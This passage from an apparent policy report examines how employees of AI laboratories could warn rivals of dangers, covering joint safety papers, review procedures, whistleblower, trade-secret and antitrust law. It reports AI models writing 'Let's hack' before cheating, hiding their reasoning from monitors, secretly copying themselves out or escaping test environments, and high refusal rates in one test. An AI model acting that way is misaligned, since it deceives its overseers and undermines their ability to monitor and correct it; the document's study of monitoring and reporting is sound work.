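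The law is least certain for moves from London to San Francisco. California's ban on noncompete clauses covers contracts signed abroad, but an English court might still order damages against someone with a home or assets in England. Few researchers would want to test this, especially if Google DeepMind is paying them to wait.

### The chance that somebody passes a warning on

Suppose that k people at one laboratory learn of a danger, and that each of them has a friend at a rival. Let p be the chance that any one of them passes the warning on in time. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one speaks is:

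1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of ten people independently has a probability p of 20% (an invented figure) of passing on a warning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The warning will probably get out even if most of them are too busy or too cautious to act. This is the best argument for relying on personal ties, and it explains why a network of fairly unreliable contacts can look reliable.

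The argument assumes that people act independently. Ten people in the same company have the same lawyers and managers, and they hear about the same dismissals. If OpenAI dismisses a colleague for talking to outsiders, all ten may become more cautious at once. The last column of the table shows the effect if this cuts p from 20% to 2% for everybody.

| People who could pass it on (k) | Chance that at least one does, p = 20% | The same after a dismissal, p = 2% |
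|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 6% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |

With ten people, the chance falls from 89% to 18%. Returning to 89% would take about 110 frightened people, more than the forum post's count of technical safety researchers at all three laboratories combined. Departures reduce the chance less than fear does. If seven of the ten leave and the other three are as willing as before, the chance is still 49%.

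Adding contacts doesn't solve the problem if everyone might be too afraid to speak at the same time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, when a danger appears, some recent event has left the whole group too frightened to speak. Then the chance that a warning gets out is at most 50%, even with a thousand contacts.

All of these percentages are invented, and the real p could be much lower even in calm times. It also has to include the chance that the friend persuades someone who can patch a server or stop a training run. If only half of the friends manage that, p falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance with ten people drops from 89% to 65%.

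Some evidence suggests that a dismissal can frighten a whole group, but it comes from people with a stake in the matter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after OpenAI dismissed them, warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Wang wrote that the message to those who remained was "you could be next" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* noted that OpenAI's current staff had not commented. Fear could explain their silence, but people often avoid discussing a colleague's dismissal in public anyway. Some may even have become more willing to speak, out of anger or because they had already decided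 to leave.

A contact with a different employer helps more than another colleague would. Suppose an outside evaluator also knows of the danger, has permission to warn the rival, and has a 30% chance of doing so in time. Even with all ten employees frightened, the chance that at least one warning gets out rises from 18% to 43%. An evaluator's staff don't lose their jobs when a laboratory dismisses someone, but they depend on the laboratory for access and on employees who are willing to talk to them. Korbak said that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, so the dismissal that frightened his colleagues may also have made them more careful with the evaluator.

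## 2025 and 2026: joint papers and the approval they need

In July 2025, before they worked at OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a public warning that employees of all three laboratories signed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but could lose this ability through their own training choices. The warning was general, so it did not reveal how any laboratory trained its models.

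### Why readable reasoning might not last

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers in one direction only, from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write the result down and read it back. A hypothetical model with 100 layers could take at most 100 consecutive steps before writing anything, so in a task that needs 1,000, it would have to write some intermediate results in its chain of thought. People can usually read these because the model learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to an outside computer, would take enough reasoning that the model would have to write some of it down.

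On easier tasks a model could reason silently, but it often thinks out loud anyway. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" when about to cheat. Thinking out loud on these tasks is only a habit, so it offers less protection.

The paper describes several ways a model's reasoning could stop being readable. Heavy training on right answers could let the text drift from ordinary English. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or looking harmless, which can teach a model to leave things out. Training that rewards only the final answer can also change the reasoning, since the same weights often produce both. Models with new designs might reason at length without writing anything.

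Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how easily they can monitor their models, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release), and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But the researchers accept that making a model slightly harder to monitor could be worthwhile if the same change made it behave much better, and they recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

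In an online discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, one reader doubted that reasoning had ever been free of pressure to look good. The reader argued that a user can get Claude to reason in Spanish about a question in English, which doesn't make the answer more accurate, so training for helpfulness evidently affects the reasoning too. A reply, apparently by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, conceded that one sentence in the paper could have been phrased better. But he cared much more about the argument that hard tasks require written reasoning. He was also sure that the paper's authors would disagree with each other about some of the exact claims.

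### How 41 people came to sign it

Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The other 13 came from universities, non-profits and other companies, including Meta and Amazon. Korbak was at the UK institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, so neither lead author worked for a laboratory. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published that November, Korbak (2025) said the two of them had written the paper with advice from Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, and Shah.

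It is less clear how the others joined, but there are some clues in the paper's references. Five of the six OpenAI authors, including Baker, had written a paper together in March on monitoring models' reasoning. Shah and Mikulik both co-wrote a Google DeepMind safety report in April, so they had probably been colleagues before Mikulik went to Anthropic. Korbak had written a 2023 paper with David Lindner and Anca Dragan, who both signed for Google DeepMind. Perhaps each adviser brought in colleagues, while Korbak and Balesni approached people they already knew. One reader in the online discussion understood that nobody had asked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation, to take part, which suggests people joined by invitation.

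Signing also did the companies little harm. The authors stated that the views were their own and not necessarily their employers'. They drew on published research, accused nobody and admitted no failure. In the earlier calculation for a warning, the advantage given away (A) was close to zero, and every company would benefit if its rivals kept their models readable.

### Why the warning was slow

The paper came out on 15 July, according to Crouse's *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (2025). A week later, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the researchers were "sounding the alarm".

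Baker and his OpenAI colleagues had already reported the most relevant experiment in March, four months before the joint paper. They found that training a model to satisfy a program that reads its reasoning makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. On 18 December, OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced tests of the kind the joint paper had called for. By then, as Korbak noted in his talk, all three laboratories had begun to discuss the subject in their system cards. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 audit of the three companies, found that none disclosed all four measures it recommends.

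A laboratory about to use a harmful training method in March 2025 would probably have finished before the joint paper appeared, although it could have read OpenAI's own paper in time. But a public warning, unlike the private messages about Heartbleed, reaches companies where nobody has a friend at the right laboratory. It can also make a later urgent message quicker to explain. Someone who phones OpenAI about hidden reasoning, for example, can now point to a text signed by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One participant in the online discussion thought the paper created "common knowledge" of the danger, though it committed nobody to anything.

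### Other joint papers and what they show

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that attacks tailored to each target could break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Its authors came from all three laboratories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, asked whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Pachocki signed that paper, as did Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The table counts authors by the employer they gave and lists Korinek, who is also a professor, under Anthropic.

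| Paper | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | Elsewhere | Pairs at different laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought paper, July 2025 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 19 | 151 |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, October 2025 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 19 | 2 |

Most of the 151 pairs on the chain-of-thought paper (11 × 6 + 11 × 5 + 6 × 5) may never have exchanged a message. A person can join a paper with 41 authors by reading a draft, suggesting a few changes and agreeing to sign.

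The 20 pairs on *The Attacker Moves Second* are better evidence of working contact, because the authors had to design attacks, run them and check the results. The paper's five main contributors included Milad Nasr of OpenAI, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind. Carlini had announced his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic seven months earlier. ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas* lists two other 2025 papers he wrote with both Nasr and Florian Tramèr, another main contributor. He therefore seems to have kept working with an established group after changing employers, and that sort of tie could carry a warning.

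But the employers had presumably approved work on one subject, and that approval would not cover a phone call about an unreleased model. These authors study attacks on models, so they would be good people to call about a new jailbreak, but less obviously useful if someone had stolen a rival's weights. Author lists also leave out some contacts. Chan and colleagues, for example, thank Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, and many staff of a policy institute for their comments.

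The intelligence explosion paper relates more directly to warnings. It recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents involving their internal AI systems to public authorities and outside auditors, and suggests that countries share information about incidents to lower the risk of conflict. Under both proposals, the information goes through governments or auditors, which may suit a serious incident but takes longer than calling the laboratory in danger.

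### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond writing papers together, and each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, date the agreement to early summer. Anthropic looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for made-up facts, scheming and resistance to jailbreaks.

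The exercise found weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts and resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also wrote that Anthropic's tests had found several areas where OpenAI's models could improve. It cautioned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests to be difficult.

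The tests took place in June and early July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, and both companies published their results on 27 August. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so some of the results covered models that GPT-5 had just replaced at the top of OpenAI's range. The companies may have told each other about serious problems before publishing.

The exercise probably required little legal work. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public API, which lets any paying customer's software use a model, and its description of the set-up doesn't mention a contract. But the two companies had to relax some of their models' safeguards, which *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes as special access to versions with fewer safeguards. Someone at each company presumably had to approve this, because the usual terms of service would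 forbid much of what the testers wanted to do.

The Information reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to a legally binding agreement for further testing, so apparently they still had none a year after a successful first exercise. Such an agreement needs lawyers on every side, who would presumably have to settle which models it covered, who could see the results, and who was responsible for any leak. These terms would matter most for unreleased models, where an early warning could prevent the most harm and the results would reveal the most to a competitor.

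### How a company approves a paper, post or talk

The laboratories say little publicly about their review procedures, but accounts by researchers and journalists give a rough idea of the steps. The roles of lawyers and communications staff in this list are partly inferred.

1. The author shows a draft to colleagues and a manager, who check that it is correct and worth publishing.
2. Other staff look for anything that could help a competitor, such as a training method or the capabilities of an unreleased model.
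3. Lawyers look for trade secrets, inventions the company might patent, obligations to other companies, and admissions that someone could use in a lawsuit. Communications staff consider how journalists and customers will read it.
4. The company approves the draft, asks for changes, delays it or refuses.
5. If some authors work elsewhere, their employers review the same text, and a change that one company requests may have to go back to the others.

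A joint paper therefore has to wait for the slowest company's review. Suppose three companies need two, three and six weeks. If they review the paper at the same time, approval takes six weeks. If one company then asks for a change that all three have to review again, approval could take twelve. A private warning from one company would at least avoid a second round of review by all three.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report from that April, in which seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to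 convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Google had openly published the work that introduced the Transformer, but one researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

The main reason for the restrictions was a wish to stay ahead of competitors, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Google had already tightened its rules in 2023, partly because of concerns that its published papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT, as Fox Business reported at the time in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google has a reasonable case, since a company that gives its expensive research to competitors may find it harder to pay for more.

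That doesn't explain everything the researchers described. They also said the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper about a weakness in OpenAI's models is almost a warning to OpenAI. Delaying publication can be sensible, but only if somebody tells OpenAI privately so that it has time to fix the weakness.

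In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) describes from his own experience how review affected security research at Google DeepMind. He wrote that getting papers approved there had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had published only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the company's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not have "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He did not publish the details of his complaints, so outsiders cannot tell how long any one paper waited.

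Carlini expected more freedom at Anthropic, where he had spent over twenty hours talking to staff, from co-founders to junior researchers. They told him that safety should not be a competitive advantage and that the company would publish research on it. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. A new employee with unvested equity is more likely to wait out a slow review than a well-known scientist with other job offers, who can push against it.

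One public dispute at OpenAI involved Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he had reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated by the company's growing hesitancy to publish research critical of AI use. This is a second-hand account of one employee's view, and his subject was not model safety. But if he was right, reviewers were considering how a finding would affect OpenAI's reputation, as well as whether it was accurate and whether it needed to stay secret. A report that a model had escaped its test environment would damage that reputation far more than a gloomy economic forecast.

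People also seek approval for things they write on their own behalf. Carlsmith showed Anthropic's communications staff his post about moving there about two weeks before he was due to start. He didn't say that they had asked for changes, or that he had to show it to them. A post with unpublished test results would presumably need closer review. The slides for a talk probably go through a similar check, but nobody can review in advance what the speaker says in conversation afterwards.

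A private message can need approval too. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid new designs that reason without writing. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one by August. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni removed the company's secrets from the OpenAI proposal and shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Both men had co-authored the chain-of-thought paper a year earlier with Pachocki, who belonged to the internal channel where Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's draft. Their co-authorship evidently reflected a lasting interest in the problem. OpenAI still dismissed Balesni that autumn, in a dispute over other contacts with Greenblatt.

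Removing secrets works for a proposal about what the whole industry should do, but it would leave little of use in an urgent warning about a training method.

### Months of review and hours to act

The published dates allow a rough comparison of speed.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| From OpenAI's March 2025 experiment to the joint paper | About four months |
| From the joint paper to OpenAI's published tests | Five months |
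| From the end of the mutual tests to publication | About seven weeks |
| Embargo on some Google DeepMind papers | Six months |
| Time in which a rival could act on an urgent warning | Hours or days |

Much of the time in the first three rows went to research, writing and editing, so the dates overstate how long the reviews took. The six-month embargo, about 4,400 hours, is all waiting time, but Google DeepMind introduced it for strategic papers, and nothing suggests the company would apply it to a message about a security breach.

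Delays would also matter more if AI research sped up. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half after AI systems had taken over all AI research. This assumes that the AI workforce keeps growing faster than new discoveries get harder, and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows progress. At ten times today's pace, a six-month embargo would cover about five years' worth of current progress, and a one-week review would cover ten weeks' worth.

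None of the three companies appears to have published a fast-track procedure for approving a safety message within hours. They may well have one internally, since large technology companies usually have security staff and lawyers on call for emergencies. The closest public equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement, because its members approved categories of information in advance. For a warning outside those categories, the researcher would presumably still have to find a lawyer and a senior manager who could judge it the same day.

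## 2025 and 2026: what the law lets an employee tell someone at a rival company

A researcher who can't get approval the same evening could still phone a friend at the rival company, but would risk dismissal or a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws restrict the employer's response only after a protected disclosure, which is a report of a kind of danger the law covers to a recipient the law names.

The table lists five laws that matter to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of them names an employee of a rival laboratory as a recipient of protected disclosures. British law could still protect a disclosure to a rival's employee in some cases, and California's wording might do so in narrow circumstances.

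| Law | Who can use it | What they must reasonably believe or suspect | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or the employer has broken the Act's safety rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee with authority to deal with the problem |
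| US trade-secret immunity | Any individual, including contractors | Somebody has broken the law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Somebody may have broken securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Anyone who learned of the problem through work, including contractors and former staff | A company has broken the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
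| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including many contractors | A crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to somebody's health or safety, among other things | The employer, a lawyer, listed regulators or whoever is responsible for the problem, and anyone else under strict conditions |

Most of these laws are meant to expose wrongdoing, usually by the employer, but an urgent warning may not involve any. If a researcher at OpenAI finds a flaw in software that Anthropic also runs, OpenAI may have done nothing illegal, and the person who most needs to know is an engineer at Anthropic who has no power over OpenAI.

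### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the only one of the five written for developers of advanced AI. It forbids them to punish a "covered employee" for making a protected report, or to use a contract to prevent such a report. For a report about a danger that breaks no law to be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

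The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

A researcher may find it hard to tell whether SB 53 protects her. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, "covered employee" could include everybody who works on information security, or only the people responsible for catastrophic risks. The law excludes contractors and the staff of outside evaluators. LawAI also objects that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be serious enough to qualify, although New York protects workers who report significant harm to one person. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion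 of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who was eligible.

SB 53 also protects only reports about what the employee's own company is doing. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI learns that Anthropic is about to use a training method that teaches models to hide their reasoning. The danger comes from Anthropic's activities, so this part of SB 53 wouldn't protect her even if she told the attorney general.

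There is a narrow argument that the Act covers a warning to someone at a rival company. Its list of recipients ends with "another covered employee" who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the reported issue. The Act defines covered employees by their duties and does not state that the person reporting and the recipient must work for the same company. A researcher who had phoned Anthropic could argue that its head of security was also a covered employee, and that the Act requires a liberal interpretation.

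I think this argument would probably fail. The reported issue has to be a danger from the sender's own company, and nobody at Anthropic has authority to investigate or correct what OpenAI does. California's older whistleblower law has a similar phrase about fellow employees, and LawAI treats SB 53's version as an internal channel. The argument is a little stronger for a flaw in shared software, since Anthropic's head of security can at least correct the flaw on Anthropic's own machines, but it would still be a poor argument to risk a job on.

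For reports that do qualify, the rules on evidence favour the employee. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation. LawAI doubts that the fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the employee might.

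Those rules matter because the two sides often disagree about why somebody lost a job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk probably wouldn't have helped her, because the harm must come from a single incident, and children who use a product separately are harmed in separate incidents.

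### Federal rules and a stalled bill

Federal trade-secret law, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law, but it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the person.

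An official may receive the secret "directly or indirectly", so a researcher might be able to report through a go-between. The lawyer may not have to be her own, since the law's next paragraph refers separately to "the attorney of the individual", so in theory she could tell a lawyer employed by a rival. But her sole purpose would have to be reporting or investigating a violation, and a call meant to stop the rival's training run has a different purpose.

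The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a separate rule, 21F-17. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A researcher could therefore tell the SEC that her company had misled investors about a serious safety failure, but the rule would not let her tell a competitor how to avoid the same failure.

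Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide if they reported a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Someone who won a case would get their job back and twice the pay they had lost.

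Even this bill would not protect a call to a rival. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and other people "working for the employer" who can deal with the problem. The words "working for the employer" rule out the argument, which California's wording allows, that someone at a rival company could qualify.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats.

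### Europe and Britain

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which the London law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, the directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It covers people who work in the EU, even on a foreign contract, and people elsewhere who have an EU contract. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract would normally fall outside it.

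The person must reasonably believe that the information is true and shows a breach. She may report through her employer's channel, to a public authority, or both. She may disclose a trade secret if that is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest. Koivula and Koch warn that it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, where a laboratory might first see an agent misbehave. Some countries have also put the directive into national law imperfectly.

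When there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of physical harm or irreversible damage, a person can go straight to the public. A newspaper interview could be safer than a discreet call to the one company that needs to know, because the directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain, and a private call doesn't do that.

British law is more flexible. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show, for example, that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. The danger can be to a single person and need not involve a breach of the law. The Act also voids a confidentiality agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected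 disclosure.

Section 43C, the part of the Act most useful to rival laboratories, lets a worker report a problem to somebody other than her employer if she reasonably believes that it relates solely or mainly to that person's conduct, or to something for which that person is legally responsible. If a Google DeepMind researcher in London had good reason to think that OpenAI was about to train a model in a way that would endanger people, she could have a good claim to protection if she told OpenAI. The Act treats a company as a person, so she would be wise to ask a friend there to connect her to somebody who can receive the report on the company's behalf.

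If the danger comes from Google DeepMind's own model, section 43C gives her no right to tell a rival. She would have to rely on section 43G or 43H, which in principle allow disclosure to anyone. Section 43G usually requires that she has already told her employer or a regulator, or that she fears retaliation or a cover-up if she does. Section 43H drops those conditions if the problem is "exceptionally serious". Under both, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances, including in her choice of recipient. A rival about to repeat a lethal mistake seems a reasonable choice, but she wouldn't know whether a tribunal agreed until months after she had warned it.

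### Trade secrets: what the sender and the receiver risk

If no exception applies, the caller may face two separate claims. One is for breaching her confidentiality agreement, which can cover information with no commercial value. The other is for misappropriating a trade secret, which under federal law can be a method or process as well as computer code, if it is valuable because the owner keeps it secret.

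A failed training method can easily meet that definition. If OpenAI spent $20 million discovering that a certain reward teaches models to hide their reasoning, Anthropic could save a similar amount by hearing about it. Because the finding has that value to a competitor, OpenAI can call it a trade secret.

The sender misappropriates a secret if she discloses it without consent, knowing she had a duty to keep it. A receiver who knows or has reason to know that a secret came by improper means can be liable just for acquiring it. Improper means include persuading somebody to break a duty of secrecy. Using the secret is also misappropriation if the receiver knows, or should know, that it came from somebody who owed such a duty.

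This gives a careful recipient a reason to cut the call short. Suppose an OpenAI employee calls a friend at Anthropic about a method that failed, and the friend tells her manager, who changes Anthropic's next training run. OpenAI could accuse the caller, the friend and Anthropic. If Anthropic was already planning the change, it would want records to prove that. Its lawyers might therefore tell staff to refuse unsolicited technical details from competitors, which would block some warnings.

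A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay for the owner's losses and any further unjust gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice those damages, so $10 million could become $30 million, plus legal fees. A person trying to prevent an accident is hardly malicious. An employer also can't claim the extra damages or legal fees from an employee if it never notified them of the immunity for reports to officials.

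Prosecution seems much less likely. Trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than the owner. They must also prove that the accused intended to injure the owner or knew the act would do so. A message that describes only what the rival needs to avoid harm is poor evidence of that intent. An employee who attached the whole training recipe would find the intent harder to deny.

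AI companies sue when they believe departing staff have taken secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before he took a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's first complaint against OpenAI because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new one.

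Those cases concern alleged copying and recruitment, so they don't show how a court would treat a safety warning. They suggest that hiring someone who knows secrets is not enough to make the new employer liable. A company that received a warning and acted on it would be in a weaker position than that employer, because the warning would be evidence that it had obtained the information.

### A technical warning and an agreement to slow down

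Competition law is about what rival companies do together, so it worries the laboratories' lawyers even when everyone involved has permission to speak. In the United States, competitors may not agree to restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement to reduce output especially harshly. They judge an exchange of information by its likely effect on competition. Three messages about the same incident could therefore carry very different risks:

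- "Switch off file previews in this product, because an agent can use them to steal passwords" helps the receiver protect its systems and reveals nothing about prices or release dates.
- "We have stopped training our next model until we understand how this happened" may be useful, but tells a competitor that a release will probably be late.
- "We'll stop training for three months if you do" proposes an agreement to slow down.

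The first message is fairly safe. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said jointly that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption for such sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, although that law has since depended on temporary extensions. Neither the joint statement nor the law was written with warnings about dangerous training methods in mind.

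Much of the apparent disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the difference between sharing a safety warning and agreeing to slow development. When Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in September 2026, he was also urging the industry to restrain the development of its most advanced systems. A few days later, according to Claims Journal, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, and compared their talks to safety work among airlines. Asianet Newsable noted that these talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or stop development. Both men could be right, since a joint slowdown may need a waiver even if a technical warning does not.

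Lehane's confidence doesn't bind anyone outside OpenAI. Customers and other private parties can bring antitrust cases and recover three times their losses, and a private suit has already accused the laboratories of collusion. A joint pause would resemble the conduct alleged in such a suit much more than a notice about a software flaw would. But any pending case makes lawyers cautious, because the other side may demand messages between the companies. A researcher's friendly remark about a delayed model could look bad in court even if nobody meant it as an offer.

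Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, or attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Loss of control is the most useful category for the laboratories because it could cover a model that escapes its test environment, even if no outside attacker is involved. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.

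It is unclear what happened to the exemption after that. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that members of Congress were still pressing for tighter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill, which suggests that they had not settled the bill's contents. If the exemption survives, it would protect companies from antitrust claims, but nothing in the reported proposal would release an employee from her confidentiality agreement, so she would still need permission to make the call.

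The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 probably changes less. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that the companies joined voluntarily. A voluntary accord can't amend the antitrust statutes or prevent private suits, but it might make federal officials more reluctant to object to cooperation they had encouraged. An external auditor who works for two laboratories could also notice that both have the same problem, though the auditor's contracts with each would determine whether it could tell them.

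### What a stock-market listing adds

According to thezvi, Anthropic filed its S-1 (the document that describes a company to investors before a listing) in late October 2026, shortly before its November listing. OpenAI was still planning its own. Filing and listing give a company new reasons to control who hears about a safety failure.

Before a listing, a company must tell prospective investors about important risks. If OpenAI had privately told Anthropic about a breakout but left it out of its filing, an investor who later lost money could use the warning to show that OpenAI knew. Lawyers would probably want to decide what the filing should say, which might take days, before anybody described the incident to a competitor.

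Once a company is listed, an SEC rule called Regulation FD generally requires it to make public any important non-public information it gives to certain market professionals, or to shareholders who seem likely to trade on it. The rule could cover some people at Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI and may still own equity there when it lists, although engineers at a rival are not an obvious target. The rule exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a quick non-disclosure agreement like the one CloudFlare's engineer accepted before hearing about Heartbleed would help here too.

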